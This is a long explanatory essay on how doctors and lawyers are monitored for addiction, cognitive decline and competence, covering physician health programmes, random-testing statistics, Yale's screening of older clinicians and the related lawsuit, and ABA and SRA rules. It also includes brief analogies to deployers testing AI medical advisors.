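McLellan and colleagues argue that the arrangement protects the public. If a report led only to punishment, they say, colleagues would be less willing to refer an addicted doctor, and more such doctors would keep working undetected. That argument depends on why doctors don't report colleagues. DesRoches, Rao and colleagues (2010) studied this question in *Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences*, using a 2009 survey of US doctors in seven specialties. Of 2,938 eligible doctors, 1,891 replied.

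Only 64% of the doctors surveyed completely agreed that doctors should report every significantly impaired or incompetent colleague. In the previous three years, 17% (309 doctors) had known directly of such a colleague in their own hospital, group or practice. Of those, 67% had reported the most recent case to a hospital, professional society or other authority. Doctors working in hospitals or clinics had done so in 76% of cases, compared with 44% for those in practices of one or two doctors, who may depend on the colleague for referrals. Graduates of foreign medical schools were also less likely to report than graduates of American schools (45% against 73%).

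The researchers asked all 309 doctors who knew of such a colleague whether they had ever kept silent for any of seven reasons. The most common was believing that someone else was dealing with the problem (19%), followed by believing that nothing would come of a report (15%) and fearing retribution (12%). Ten percent thought reporting was not their responsibility, and 9% thought the colleague would be punished excessively. American Medical News (2010) lists the other two, each at 8%: not knowing how to report, and feeling that the same thing could easily happen to them. These are percentages of all 309 doctors, although the newspaper presents them as percentages of those who did not report. The percentage for each reason was therefore higher among the doctors who kept silent.

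A confidential programme may reassure a doctor who fears ruining a colleague, but it does little for one who assumes that someone else has already reported the problem, which was the most common reason for not reporting. Most states had such programmes at the time of the survey, yet a third of the doctors who knew of a case had not reported the latest one. However, the survey grouped impairment with incompetence, and a treatment programme offers no obvious remedy for incompetence. The survey also relied on doctors' judgements of their colleagues, some of which may have been wrong.

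*Success Rates of Monitoring for Healthcare Professionals with a Substance Use Disorder* (Geuijen, van den Broek and colleagues, 2021) reports that European programmes in countries such as Norway, Spain and the UK offer free services, and that 45% to 75% of their participants refer themselves. The UK programme has no formal links with regulators. Perhaps doctors come forward sooner when a programme cannot easily lead to the loss of their licence, but free treatment could also explain the rate of self-referral. A programme with no link to a regulator also has less power over a doctor who stops cooperating.

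### How many doctors recover

McLellan and colleagues could follow 802 of their 904 doctors. The other 102 had moved away, 78 by transferring to another state's programme and 24 without contacting their programme, possibly to escape monitoring. Five years after the contracts began, 631 of the 802 (79%) were licensed and working, 589 of them in medicine. Boards had revoked 87 licences, 28 doctors had retired or left practice, and 30 had died, six of them by suicide. The records did not show what had happened to the remaining 26.

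The study's best-known result, that 81% of doctors never tested positive during monitoring, covers only the 647 who completed their contract or had it extended. The other 155 failed to complete theirs, including 48 who lost their licence after a significant relapse. Of all 802 doctors, 521 (65%) stayed in the programme and had no positive test.

Patients appear to have suffered little harm, although the evidence is thin. The records of the 647 doctors described 159 incidents of substance misuse. Ten happened while the doctor was on duty or on call, and one involved recorded harm to patients from overprescribing. The records would not include any harm that nobody connected with the doctor's drinking or drug use.

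These results look better than those of ordinary addiction treatment, after which 40% to 60% of patients relapse within six months. However, the study had no control group of similar addicted doctors outside a programme. Doctors can often afford long treatment, and they have a well-paid career to lose. The study cannot separate the effects on their recovery of the treatment, the tests, the threat to their licence and their circumstances before they enrolled.

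The choice of programmes may also have made the results look better. McLellan and colleagues could use only the 16 with suitable electronic records, and they acknowledge that these may have been among the best funded or best led. The programmes' own records staff extracted the data under the researchers' supervision, and one researcher, Gregory Skipper, worked for Alabama's programme. Lawson, a doctor at Georgetown University's law school, complained in a published letter that articles about these programmes usually give an "overly rosy picture" of their effectiveness.

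Later research has added more cases but no controlled comparison. Geuijen and colleagues pooled 29 observational studies and estimated that 72% of health professionals in monitoring stayed abstinent (95% confidence interval 63% to 80%) and 77% were working at the end of follow-up (61% to 90%). They found signs, stronger for work than for abstinence, that studies with poor results had gone unpublished. Abstinence was 79% in studies where monitoring began after treatment and lower where the two began together (61% in the paper's abstract, 53% in its results section). This gap probably arises largely because people who drop out of treatment never enter studies where monitoring begins afterwards.

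Ontario's programme had results close to the American ones. Brewster, Kaufmann and colleagues (2008), in *Characteristics and outcomes of doctors in a substance dependence monitoring programme*, followed 100 doctors and found no known relapse in 71. Another 14 relapsed but still completed the programme.

The Utah results are less encouraging. Olufemi and colleagues examined the records of 183 health professionals, including 111 nurses and only 33 doctors. Just under half returned to alcohol or drugs, most often in the first year. Of the 102 who enrolled early enough for five years of follow-up, 81% completed monitoring, but only 56% were then known to be working full-time in healthcare. The programme had no employment record for almost a quarter of them.

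Utah's higher relapse figure may reflect broader counting and more thorough testing rather than a less effective programme. The researchers counted relapses that participants admitted as well as positive tests, and they included people who later dropped out. Utah also used hair, fingernail, blood and breath tests, which can catch use that a urine test would miss.

### What random tests can catch

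Suppose one episode of drinking or drug use remains detectable for 3 days, and a programme tests a doctor on 50 randomly chosen days a year. Each test has a 3 in 365 chance of falling within those 3 days, so the chance that all 50 miss the episode is (1 − 3/365)^50, or about 66%. The programme catches a single episode about 34% of the time. If the doctor has five separate episodes, the chance of missing them all is 0.66^5, or about 13%, so the programme catches at least one about 87% of the time.

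The doctors in McLellan and colleagues' study were tested less often than this, about 20 times a year on average (94 tests over 56 months). The table shows the effect of this lower frequency, and of using a test that can detect use for three weeks instead of three days.

| Random tests a year | Days an episode stays detectable | Chance of catching one episode | Chance of catching at least one of five |
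|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 34% | 87% |
| 20 | 3 | 15% | 56% |
| 20 | 21 | 69% | more than 99% |

A test that detects drinking over a longer period can therefore make up for less frequent testing. Alcohol itself usually leaves the urine within a day or so, but a blood test for phosphatidylethanol, one of the tests used in Utah, can reveal heavy drinking over the previous few weeks.

Random timing matters because it keeps doctors from planning their drinking around the tests. Fifty tests at equal intervals, about one a week, would catch 41% of episodes that began at arbitrary times, more than random testing would, because the tests never bunch together. But a doctor who knew the dates could drink straight after each test and be clean for the next one. Under a random schedule, a test could fall on any day, even the day after the last one. The prospect of a test may also prevent some episodes,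 an effect not included in these calculations.

The example assumes that every day is equally likely to be a test day. In the programmes McLellan and colleagues studied, doctors phoned in only on workdays. If a programme spread 50 tests over 260 workdays, only a Monday test could catch a doctor who drank on Friday evening and was clear by Tuesday. The chance of a test that Monday is about 18%. The example also assumes that the episodes do not overlap, that the doctor attends every test and that the test never fails. Participants sometimes miss tests, and in Utah 17.5% had abnormal results, such as a diluted sample, during their first year.

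*Setting the Standard for Recovery* (2009), another analysis of the same 904 doctors, states that tests "rapidly identified any return to substance use". That cannot be true of single lapses, because with 20 tests a year, each detecting only the previous three days' use, the programme would miss about 85% of them. A doctor who drank once a month for 56 months would almost certainly have tested positive. The clean records of 81% of the doctors are therefore good evidence that few of them relapsed persistently, but much weaker evidence that they abstained completely.

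### Coercion, conflicts of interest and appeals

Some critics of the programmes have worked in them. In *Do programs to help doctors with substance abuse treat them fairly?*, Boyd (2016) describes developing doubts during six years as an associate director of the Massachusetts programme. Harvard Medical School reported that Boyd and John Knight, a paediatrician who had also been involved with that programme, reviewed programmes across the country and concluded that they had too little oversight and no clear standards.

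Their central worry is coercion. A doctor who disputes the evaluation or the proposed treatment can refuse, but the programme may then inform the licensing board, so doctors may accept unnecessary treatment to protect their careers. In reply, a *Letter to the Editor* (2016) in the American Medical Association's ethics journal argues that the programmes are voluntary and that employers and boards make doctors attend. The letter is right about who holds the formal power, but that hardly answers the complaint. All the doctors in McLellan and colleagues' study were under either a formal order or an implied threat, and what the programme tells the board can decide whether the board acts.

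Wrongly enrolled doctors would also inflate success rates. A doctor who never had an addiction would find it easy to stay abstinent for five years, and the programme would count that as a success. Geuijen and colleagues raise this possibility and note that more than two-thirds of the studies they pooled did not specify how the doctors were diagnosed.

North Carolina's state auditor investigated the state's physician health programme after several doctors alleged that it had intimidated colleagues into unnecessary treatment. Outside experts reviewed a random sample of 110 files from the 1,140 doctors whom the programme had evaluated over ten years, and concluded that every file contained enough evidence to justify sending the doctor to a treatment centre (North Carolina Office of the State Auditor, *North Carolina Physicians Health Program*, 2014).

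This is the best evidence against the charge of widespread abuse, but it does not rule out individual injustices. Finding no unjustified referrals in a sample of 110 is statistically compatible with about 30 unjustified referrals among all 1,140 doctors. The experts also interviewed 38 former participants, but they relied largely on files that the programme itself had compiled.

The auditors concluded that any abuse might have gone unnoticed. A doctor who disputed an evaluation had to complain in writing to the programme's medical director and clinical director, who may have made the initial assessment themselves. The directors presented the complaint to a committee and then helped decide it. The doctor could not attend or see the case file. Members of the licensing board also sat on the committee, so a doctor who complained risked being identified to the board.

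Financial conflicts of interest made the problem worse. The programme referred doctors to about 19 centres, all of which offered both evaluation and treatment, so a centre could profit from finding that a doctor needed treatment. An evaluation could cost $4,500, and a twelve-week course of treatment $46,000. In 2012, 11 of the 82 doctors who had treatment were treated at the centre that had evaluated them. The centres also contributed about $13,700 towards a retreat for the programme that year. The sum was small, but the programme's national federation had guidelines against such conflicts of interest.

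The licensing board accepted the recommendations and withdrew its members from the committee. The North Carolina Office of the State Auditor's *North Carolina Physicians Health Program Follow-Up Audit* (2019) found that the programme had made the requested changes. Doctors could now see their records and present their case to a panel of three medical professionals independent of both the programme and the board. The auditors examined all seven disputes that had gone to the panel and were satisfied with the procedure in each, but did not report how many doctors had won. Three months later, doctors and patients were still complaining of unfair treatment, according to WTVD's *I-Team* (2019), a local television investigation.

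In a class action that began in 2015, three nurses, a physician assistant and others sued over Michigan's Health Professional Recovery Program. Chapman Law Group's *First Amended Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* named the company that ran the programme, the state licensing department and several officials. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan dismissed some of the claims and allowed others to proceed, without deciding whether the programme had treated anyone unlawfully.

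The accusations have continued. In August 2026, the Association of American Physicians and Surgeons, a doctors' advocacy group, accused the programmes of excessive testing and expensive treatment for false diagnoses in a press release, *Physician Health Programs Need Reform* (2026). The North Carolina file review is evidence against the claim about diagnoses, but only for one state and cases up to 2012.

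Patients' advocates object instead to the programmes' secrecy. California closed its confidential programme in 2008 after complaints of poor monitoring, and the Medical Board of California now wants a new one. The board is sponsoring a bill, AB 408, which its *Legislative Analysis* (2026) describes as a way to identify and treat ill doctors early. Opponents include Tina Minasian, who was left with lifelong injuries by a surgeon enrolled in the old programme, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Bill To Create Secret Doctor Drug Treatment Program Will Not Move Forward* (2025). The last action listed on CalMatters' bill tracker, *AB 408*, is a committee hearing on 26 June 2026 that the bill's author cancelled.

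Testing can also be public. In June 2026 California's medical board ordered a plastic surgeon to stop practising after three positive alcohol tests in ten days (Grabish, 2026, *Plastic surgeon on probation with medical board ordered to stop working*). The board could act quickly because the surgeon was already on probation. But probation covers only doctors the board has already identified, and confidential programmes exist to reach the others.

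### Monitoring for one known condition

This monitoring, whether confidential or public, targets one known, measurable condition. An evaluator identifies the problem before testing begins, and alcohol and drugs leave traces that a laboratory can detect. A panel of 20 substances will miss a drug that is not on it, and no urine test can reveal failing clinical judgement. Because each test detects only specific things, programmes test doctors with a diagnosed problem. Screening doctors under no suspicion requires first deciding what to look for.

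A deployer could use the same method for a known fault in an AI advisor. If an advisor had once recommended dangerous doses of a blood thinner, the deployer could insert dosing questions among real users' questions at random times, and withdraw the advisor if it repeated the error. The deployer could run thousands of these checks a year, and a fault that lasted until the next model update would be detectable for much longer than alcohol from a drink. But the checks would miss an error about another drug unless they included questions about that drug too.

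## Testing older doctors who show no signs of impairment

Hospitals that screen their older doctors are looking for undiagnosed cognitive decline in people nobody has complained about, whereas random drug tests suit doctors with a diagnosed problem. Doctors aged 65 or over made up 22.4% of American doctors seeing patients in 2025, about double their share in 2005, according to KFF Health News' *When the Doctor Needs a Checkup*.

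Hospitals cannot rely on older doctors to report their own cognitive decline, because the decline can weaken their ability to notice it. *A rationale and framework for addressing physician cognitive impairment* cites a review in which the doctors who did worst on tests of competence were the most confident in their abilities. Colleagues may mistake the early signs for tiredness or stress, and many do not report an impairment even when they recognise it.

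### The Yale programme

Doctors need a hospital's permission, known as privileges, to treat patients there. At Yale New Haven Hospital in Connecticut, they must renew it every two years. Since 2016 the hospital has required clinicians aged 70 or over, selected by age alone, to take an eye examination and a set of cognitive tests before each renewal. *Cognitive testing of older clinicians prior to recredentialing* (Cooney and Balcezak, 2020) reported the results for the 141 clinicians tested between October 2016 and January 2019. Their average age was 74, and 125 of them were doctors. The others included nurses, dentists and psychologists.

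*How Yale's Flagship Hospital Determines Aging Clinicians' Fitness to Practice* (Cheney, 2020) describes 16 short tests that a neuropsychologist gave each clinician, taking 50 to 90 minutes in total. The tests covered memory, concentration, verbal fluency, visual reasoning, and speed and accuracy under pressure. Three measured executive function, which includes the ability to adapt one's behaviour to new circumstances. The tests did not measure medical knowledge, which a doctor might retain long after these abilities had begun to fail.

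A committee considered each result in light of the clinician's job, with no fixed pass mark. Its members included the neuropsychologist, a geriatrician and the hospital's current and former chief medical officers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Yale required cognitive testing for older physicians* (2020) explains that trouble with spatial relationships, for example, counted for more in a surgeon. The table combines the counts that Cheney and The Hospitalist, a medical newspaper, took from the Yale paper.

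| Committee's conclusion | Clinicians | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Normal results | 81 (57%) | Renewed, with new tests in two years |
| Minor abnormalities | 34 (24%) | Renewed, with new tests in one year |
| Cleared after fuller testing | 8 (6%) | Renewed |
| Deficits likely to impair independent practice | 18 (13%) | 6 retired; 12 agreed to work under close supervision |

Nine of the 18 were 80 or older, but five were under 75. Nobody had previously reported any of them for poor performance. In an interview with The Hospitalist, psychiatrist Carl Cohen asked whether colleagues had failed to report them or whether they had compensated well enough to avoid detection.

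Other hospitals have had different results. KFF Health News reports that Hartford HealthCare, also in Connecticut, found some cognitive impairment in 14.4% of the 160 practitioners it screened in its first two years. The University of Virginia's health system has screened about 200 since 2011, and the results significantly changed a doctor's practice or privileges in only four cases. Differences in method probably explain more of this gap than differences between the doctors. Hospitals use different tests and thresholds, and a finding of "some impairment" is much easier to reach than a decision to restrict someone's work. Virginia's assessors also do not share results with hospital leaders, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges.

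Yale keeps its tests secret so that clinicians cannot practise for them, but this also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the tests work elsewhere. *A Pilot Study of a Screening Process* points out that the Yale paper did not specify the tests, and describes in detail its own screen, which was trialled with 30 doctors aged 50 or over.

### How many of the doctors flagged are impaired

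Two numbers describe a screening test's accuracy: sensitivity, the share of impaired people it flags, and specificity, the share of unimpaired people it clears. A false positive is an unimpaired person the test flags.

Suppose a hospital tests 1,000 older doctors, of whom 5% are impaired, with a test that has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The test flags 40 of the 50 impaired doctors and misses 10. It also flags 10% of the 950 unimpaired doctors, which is 95 people. The hospital now has 135 flagged doctors, of whom only 40, or about 30%, are impaired. As a formula:

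(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.040 / 0.135 ≈ 0.30

Unimpaired doctors greatly outnumber impaired ones, so even a test that classifies most doctors correctly can flag more unimpaired doctors than impaired ones. The proportion of flagged doctors who are unimpaired depends heavily on how common impairment is in the group. The table shows results for the same test at different rates of impairment.

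| Share of doctors impaired | Impaired doctors flagged, per 1,000 tested | Unimpaired doctors flagged | Share of flagged doctors who are impaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 13% | 104 | 87 | 54% |

Hospitals deal with false positives by following the screen with a fuller examination. If a second test were as accurate as the first and made its errors independently, it would flag 32 of the 40 impaired doctors again but only about 10 of the 95 others. About 77% of the doctors flagged twice would be impaired. However, the second test would clear eight impaired doctors, so the two together would miss 18 of the original 50. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, since a doctor who does badly because of anxiety or lack of sleep may do badly both times.

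At Yale, 14 of the clinicians whose results raised concern had the fuller examination, and the hospital renewed the privileges of eight. In a journal editorial quoted in The Hospitalist, the doctors Katrina Armstrong and Eileen Reynolds wrote that the false-positive rate "could be as high as 57%". That is eight of the 14, but a false-positive rate is usually the share of all fit clinicians whom a test flags. If the committee's final decisions were all correct, 123 of the 141 clinicians were fit and the screen wrongly sent eight of them for further evaluation, or about 7%. But the hospital renewed the other 115 without a full examination, so nobody knows how many impaired clinicians the screen missed.

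### Whether test scores predict harm to patients

In all these calculations, "impaired" means impaired at medical work, but the Yale tests measured cognition. The tests protect patients only if doctors with low scores give worse care.

The evidence that care gets worse as doctors age is reasonable but mixed. *Physicians and Cognitive Decline* (2022), an article in a journal for medical regulators, reports that an Ontario peer-assessment programme found gross deficiencies in the practices of 22% of doctors over 75, 16% of those aged 50 to 74, and 9% of those under 50. The Hospitalist cites a study of 736,537 hospital stays under Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, which found that older doctors' patients were more likely to die within 30 days, except when the doctor treated many patients. Undark's *Screening Older Doctors* (2020) reports that studies have found higher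 death rates among older surgeons' patients for cardiovascular procedures, but among younger surgeons' patients for gastrointestinal ones.

These studies compare doctors by age and do not show that a test score identifies the dangerous ones. Supporters of screening point out that doctors whom regulators refer for assessment often turn out to have cognitive impairment, but that does not show that many doctors with low scores are in trouble. *Physicians and Cognitive Decline* supports screening but acknowledges that no set of tests has been shown to predict the quality of a doctor's care reliably. Experts have also not established what level of cognitive impairment endangers patients.

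A doctor who practises badly can also do well on cognitive tests. Herbert Rakatansky, who chairs a committee overseeing Rhode Island's physician health program, told Undark about an older doctor whom colleagues had reported for substandard care and forgetfulness. The doctor's cognitive tests showed no significant abnormality, and the results were slightly better two years later. Rakatansky concluded that the only real way to assess a doctor's competence is to watch the doctor practise.

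We can't tell from one case how often this happens, and it is hard to dispute that some of the abilities tested matter for the job. William Perry, a neuropsychologist at the University of California San Diego, gives the examples of a neurosurgeon with poor hand-eye coordination and a radiologist who has trouble scanning an image. The neurologist Jeffrey Saver has suggested a sensible compromise, in which doctors with intermediate scores would have their clinical work assessed, perhaps by direct observation, rather than be judged on the score alone.

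Yale's results cannot provide the missing evidence, because the 18 clinicians with serious deficits retired or accepted supervision, and no one can know how their patients would otherwise have fared. The hospital could instead have reviewers who did not know the scores compare patient records from before the tests for clinicians who did badly and clinicians who did well. With only 18 in the first group, several hospitals would probably need to pool their records to get a clear answer.

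### The discrimination suit

Irwin Nash, a pathologist who had worked at Yale for 42 years, passed the tests but complained to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which sued the hospital in February 2020. Its complaint, *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Yale New Haven Hospital, Inc* (2020), relies on two laws. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act forbids employers to treat people worse because of their age, and the EEOC objects that the hospital tests people over 70 without any sign that their abilities have declined. The Americans with Disabilities Act allows an employer to require a medical examination only if it is "job-related and consistent with business necessity".

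The EEOC also points out that the hospital already reviews every clinician's skills every two years, whatever their age, and can order a closer evaluation if it sees a worrying pattern. These reviews are a less discriminatory way to look for unfit doctors, but they do not seem to have caught the 18. According to the complaint, the hospital had applied the policy to 145 people by April 2019, and five of them refused the tests and either resigned or changed their status, an effect that test results alone would not show.

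The hospital replied that neither law applied, because doctors such as Nash work for the medical school and only hold privileges at the hospital. It also defended the tests as job-related and necessary. In 2022 the EEOC told the court that the hospital had admitted it had no evidence that the policy made patients safer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Yale Lacks Proof Testing Older Doctors Aided Safety, EEOC Says* (2022). The admission is a problem for the hospital, which has to prove business necessity. Still, harms that a hospital prevents go unrecorded, and a fall in patient deaths would be hard to show in a programme with 141 participants, even if it worked. The court refused to let the EEOC seek an early ruling on the disability claim.

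The case is heading for trial after the court refused both sides' requests to decide in their favour without one, as Colvin (2026) reported in *Yale New Haven Hospital can’t ditch lawsuit over age-biased physician test* in October. Both sides agree that age is the best single indicator of cognitive decline and that the decline can be hard to detect, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *EEOC Lawsuit Against Yale for Age Discrimination Will Proceed* (2026). They disagree about whether the tests are vital to patient safety and whether they cover too many people. The court held that using 70 as a threshold raises questions of fact, including how well the policy works.

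### What hospitals and licensing boards have done

The suit has discouraged other hospitals. Early in 2026, KFF Health News reported that Yale's programme was continuing, but that Hartford HealthCare and Driscoll Children's Hospital in Texas had paused or closed theirs. It also reported that few new ones had started. Thomas Gallagher, a doctor and bioethicist at the University of Washington, guessed that the United States, which has more than 6,000 hospitals, had up to 200 programmes. Gallagher and colleagues have proposed making the programmes fairer through confidentiality and a right of appeal. Most national medical organisations recommend only voluntary screening and reporting by colleagues.

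Before the suit, Stanford's hospitals had dropped mandatory cognitive tests after the faculty objected, and Utah had passed a 2018 law banning age-based testing of doctors.

State licensing boards face less legal risk than hospitals, because the age discrimination law covers only employers. *Physicians and Cognitive Decline* urged boards to start screening programmes, which would also reach doctors in independent practice. American boards have instead relied on complaints and on what doctors declare about their health when they renew a licence. In Canada, by contrast, Ontario's regulator reviews a doctor's practice at 70 and every five years after that, and Manitoba's audits doctors' competence at 75.

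### Testing everyone or testing by age

Some critics would keep the tests but give them to doctors of all ages. *Cognitive Screening for Senior Physicians* argues that testing only older doctors may be too narrow, since cognitive impairment occurs at every career stage among doctors referred over their behaviour or performance. Testing everyone would also remove the complaint of age discrimination, and doctors might feel less stigma about a test that all their colleagues take.

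The drawback is the number of false positives. If 1% of younger doctors were impaired, the test in the worked example would be wrong about 93% of those it flagged. Every flagged doctor would need a fuller examination, and those who were not impaired might spend weeks worrying needlessly about their careers. A hospital could raise the threshold for flagging a doctor, but it would then miss more impaired doctors. Universal testing would become more attractive if researchers developed a quick test with very high specificity.

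Testing everyone would be fairer to older doctors, but it would not make the scores any better at predicting harm. The Canadian reviews examine doctors' actual work, but they still single doctors out by age. A hospital could avoid both problems by regularly reviewing a sample of every doctor's work and reserving cognitive tests for those whose work raised concern. This would cost more than a 90-minute test, and reviewers would need enough cases from each doctor to tell a decline from bad luck. It would also come too late for some patients, because a review can detect a decline only after it has affected care. Even so, it would probably measure fitness to practise better than a memory test or the appraisals that UK revalidation relies on.

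### Screening an AI advisor that seems to be working well

A deployer that gives medical exam questions to an AI advisor that has shown no sign of a fault is in much the same position as Yale, which tested older doctors who showed no signs of impairment. A low score is a good reason to withdraw the advisor only if somebody has shown that low-scoring versions give real users worse advice.

A deployer can check whether the exam predicts dangerous answers more easily than a hospital can. It could give several versions of the advisor a random sample of real users' past questions and ask doctors to grade the answers without knowing which version wrote them. It could include versions that failed the exam, because no patient would act on their answers, whereas a hospital cannot let a doctor it believes to be impaired keep treating patients to see what happens. If the versions with high exam scores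 gave as many dangerous answers as the rest, the exam would be useless as a screen. The comparison would still miss some failures, such as when a patient misreads a correct answer.

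## Lawyers: complaints, assistance programmes and AI legal advice

Lawyers face fewer routine checks than doctors after they qualify. Most American states require continuing education, often about twelve hours a year, but lawyers can usually meet the requirement just by attending. They do not normally have to retake the bar exam or submit their work for periodic review. They also have no equivalent of the hospital privileges that Yale New Haven made conditional on cognitive tests. Their fitness to practise usually comes into question only when somebody complains.

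Clients, like patients, often cannot judge the quality of the work done for them. A client will probably hear about a missed court deadline, but a mistake in a will may not surface until the person who signed it has died. In litigation, the other side gains by exposing a lawyer's errors, which is a safeguard that medicine lacks, but it does not protect a client whose lawyer wrongly advises against suing.

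Complaints can also accumulate without leading to public discipline. In 2022 California's bar disclosed that it had received 205 complaints over four decades about Thomas Girardi, a prominent trial lawyer who stole settlement money from clients. The bar had not publicly disciplined him before the thefts became news in late 2020.

### What colleagues must do about an impaired lawyer

The American Bar Association (ABA), a national lawyers' organisation, publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which states adopt with their own changes. Several of them bear on impairment:

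- Rule 1.1 requires competent representation, meaning the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that a case reasonably needs.
- Rule 1.16(a)(2) requires lawyers to withdraw from a case if a physical or mental condition materially impairs their ability to represent the client.
- Rules 5.1 and 5.3 require partners and supervisors to take reasonable steps to ensure that other lawyers, and assistants who are not lawyers, meet professional standards.
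- Rule 8.3 requires lawyers to report a colleague if they know of a violation that raises a substantial question about the colleague's honesty, trustworthiness or fitness as a lawyer.

The withdrawal rule relies on lawyers to recognise their own impairment, but they, like doctors, may fail to do so. In 2003 the ABA's ethics committee issued two opinions on what colleagues should do about an impaired lawyer.

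ABA Formal Opinion 03-429 sets out a law firm's obligations when one of its lawyers is mentally impaired. *ABA Defines Law Firm Obligations on Lawyer's Mental Impairment* (Emanuel, 2003) explains that the opinion covers temporary and permanent impairment, including the effects of Alzheimer's disease and alcoholism, but covers physical illness only where it affects the mind. According to the ABA Journal, the committee that issued the opinion held that impaired lawyers owe their clients the same competence as any other lawyer. The firm must therefore supervise the lawyer closely, change the lawyer's duties or take the lawyer off cases. Not every condition requires such steps, and Arizona Attorney (2020), the state bar's magazine, stresses the word "materially" in the withdrawal rule and notes that a firm can accommodate some impairments.

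If the impaired lawyer has already broken a rule, the firm may have to report it. But the committee saw no duty to report if the impairment had ended, or if close supervision removed the risk of further violations. A firm can therefore deal with an impaired partner privately, and the regulator may never find out.

Formal Opinion 03-431 deals with lawyers outside the impaired lawyer's firm, such as an opponent who notices that the other side's lawyer is confused in court. Rule 8.3 covers violations rather than illnesses, but the committee reasoned that a lawyer who keeps representing clients despite a materially impairing condition has broken the withdrawal rule, and that the other lawyer must report this violation. Telling an assistance programme does not satisfy this duty. However, the reporting lawyer may not reveal a client's confidential information without the client's consent.

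Signs of decline alone do not oblige colleagues to report a lawyer to disciplinary officials. The Law for Lawyers Today (2014), a legal ethics blog, describes a Kansas opinion in which the ethics committee urged colleagues of a forgetful lawyer to refer the lawyer to the state's assistance programme. A disciplinary report becomes mandatory only once there is a violation, and by then a client may already have suffered. The GMC, by contrast, can act on a separate health ground before an ill doctor harms anyone.

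The rules also vary between states. California did not require lawyers to report one another until August 2023, after the Girardi scandal. The following January, a draft of the State Bar of California's *Formal Opinion No. 2021-206* (2024) addressed lawyers' obligations when a colleague's possible mental impairment leads to a violation. Many American lawyers work alone, with no partner or supervisor to watch them. Among doctors, those in the smallest practices were the least likely to report an impaired colleague.

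### Drinking, depression and assistance programmes

The best-known study of lawyers' health is *The Prevalence of Substance Use and Other Mental Health Concerns Among American Attorneys*, by Krill, Johnson and Albert (2016). They surveyed 12,825 licensed, working lawyers in 19 states. On a ten-question screening test, 20.6% of those who completed it had scores suggesting hazardous, harmful or possibly dependent drinking, compared with 11.8% in an earlier study of a highly educated workforce. On a shorter version, which asks only how much and how often people drink, 36.4% of lawyers screened positive, against about 15% of doctors in other research. In the same survey, 28% of lawyers had symptoms of depression, 19% of anxiety and 23% of stress. Younger lawyers had worse drinking scores than older ones, so screening by age, as hospitals do for cognitive decline, would miss much of this problem.

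State bars sent the survey to their members, and those who chose to answer may not have been typical. A positive screen is not a diagnosis, and many of the lawyers who screened positive were probably doing their jobs well.

For *Stress, Drink, Leave*, Anker and Krill (2021) partly addressed the sampling problem by inviting randomly selected lawyers in California and Washington, D.C. Of the 2,863 in their sample, 56% of women and 46% of men reported risky drinking. Both surveys found that risky drinking was common, but they covered different places and used different methods, so they do not establish that drinking has increased. The North Carolina State Bar says lawyers' rates of depression and substance abuse are about twice those of the general population.

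Lawyer assistance programmes offer evaluation, counselling and referral to treatment. Ohio's Supreme Court and state bar association fund a programme that also helps judges and law students. Much of this work is voluntary and confidential. Rule 8.3 exempts lawyers from the duty to report what they learn through an approved programme, so that people can speak freely there. Lawyers in Krill, Johnson and Albert's survey named fear of others finding out among the main barriers to seeking help.

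Some lawyers enter a programme through the disciplinary process. The ABA's model procedure lets disciplinary counsel divert a case of lesser misconduct, such as failing to return a client's calls. The lawyer signs a contract that may require treatment, training in office management or supervision by another lawyer. Counsel dismisses the complaint if the lawyer keeps to the contract; otherwise, the case resumes. Diversion is not available for theft of client money, dishonesty or conduct that seriously harmed a client.

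In more serious cases, a court can impose probation, which lets the lawyer keep practising under conditions such as random drug tests, regular reports from a treatment provider, or audits of client accounts. The ABA's model rules reserve probation for lawyers who are unlikely to harm the public while they recover and whose compliance can be supervised. The threat of losing a licence works much as it does in physician health programs, but researchers have published far less about outcomes for monitored lawyers than for monitored doctors.

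In 2018 the High Court in London held that mental ill health and pressure at work would not normally save a dishonest solicitor from being struck off. The question is still disputed. Rose (2026) reported in *SRA "failed" struck-off solicitor with mental health difficulties* that in December 2026 a solicitor struck off for misleading a client accused the regulator of breaking its promises on mental health.

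### Continuing competence in England and Wales

In 2016 that regulator, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), dropped its requirement of 16 hours' training a year. Solicitors in England and Wales now decide what they need to learn. When they renew their practising certificates each year, they must declare that they have reflected on their work, addressed any gaps and kept their knowledge of their obligations up to date. The SRA can stop solicitors who do not declare this from practising unsupervised.

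The SRA's *Annual assessment of continuing competence 2026* (2026) reports that 606 solicitors declared in 2025 that they had not met these requirements. The SRA accepted most of their explanations, such as illness or maternity leave, and was satisfied with the rest after asking for more information. In 2024 it restricted ten solicitors, according to its consultation paper *Strengthening our continuing competence approach* (2026). The declaration identifies solicitors who know they have fallen behind and are willing to admit it.

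The SRA does check some declarations. It examined the training records of 123 criminal and civil lawyers and found that all of them had done some learning in the past year. Just under half of the records did not explain how the solicitor had identified the need for that learning, and the reviewers did not assess the quality of the training. The SRA also inspects firms in areas of law where it has concerns, such as conveyancing and immigration.

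Complaints remain a major source of information. Reports to the SRA about competence rose from 2,720 in 2024 to 4,038 in 2025. Reports of every kind grew at about the same rate, and the total includes reports the SRA took no action on, so the increase does not show that solicitors became less competent. In 19 cases that did not reach an investigation, the SRA asked the firms to declare that they had fixed the problem or that their staff were competent, and it accepted every declaration.

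In April 2026 the SRA proposed requiring solicitors to keep learning records and discuss ethics with other solicitors every year. It could also order specific training where it had a concern. The consultation closed in July. Legal Futures' *Ethics, AI, wellbeing and supervision to the fore in competence review* (2026) describes another consultation, on revising the SRA's statement of what a competent solicitor can do. Under the revised statement, solicitors would have to check research done with AI against primary sources, and supervisors would have to oversee the use of technology.

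The SRA also wants to rely less on reacting to individual cases. Its draft strategy for 2027 to 2030 would have it supervise risks in firms and markets as well as individuals (Rose, 2026, *SRA sets out plan for "comprehensive regulatory supervision function"*). It is also considering alternatives to formal investigations (Legal Futures, 2026, *SRA to explore “alternative regulatory tools” to investigations*). Supervising firms suits AI because a firm can hold a licence even when software does most of its work.

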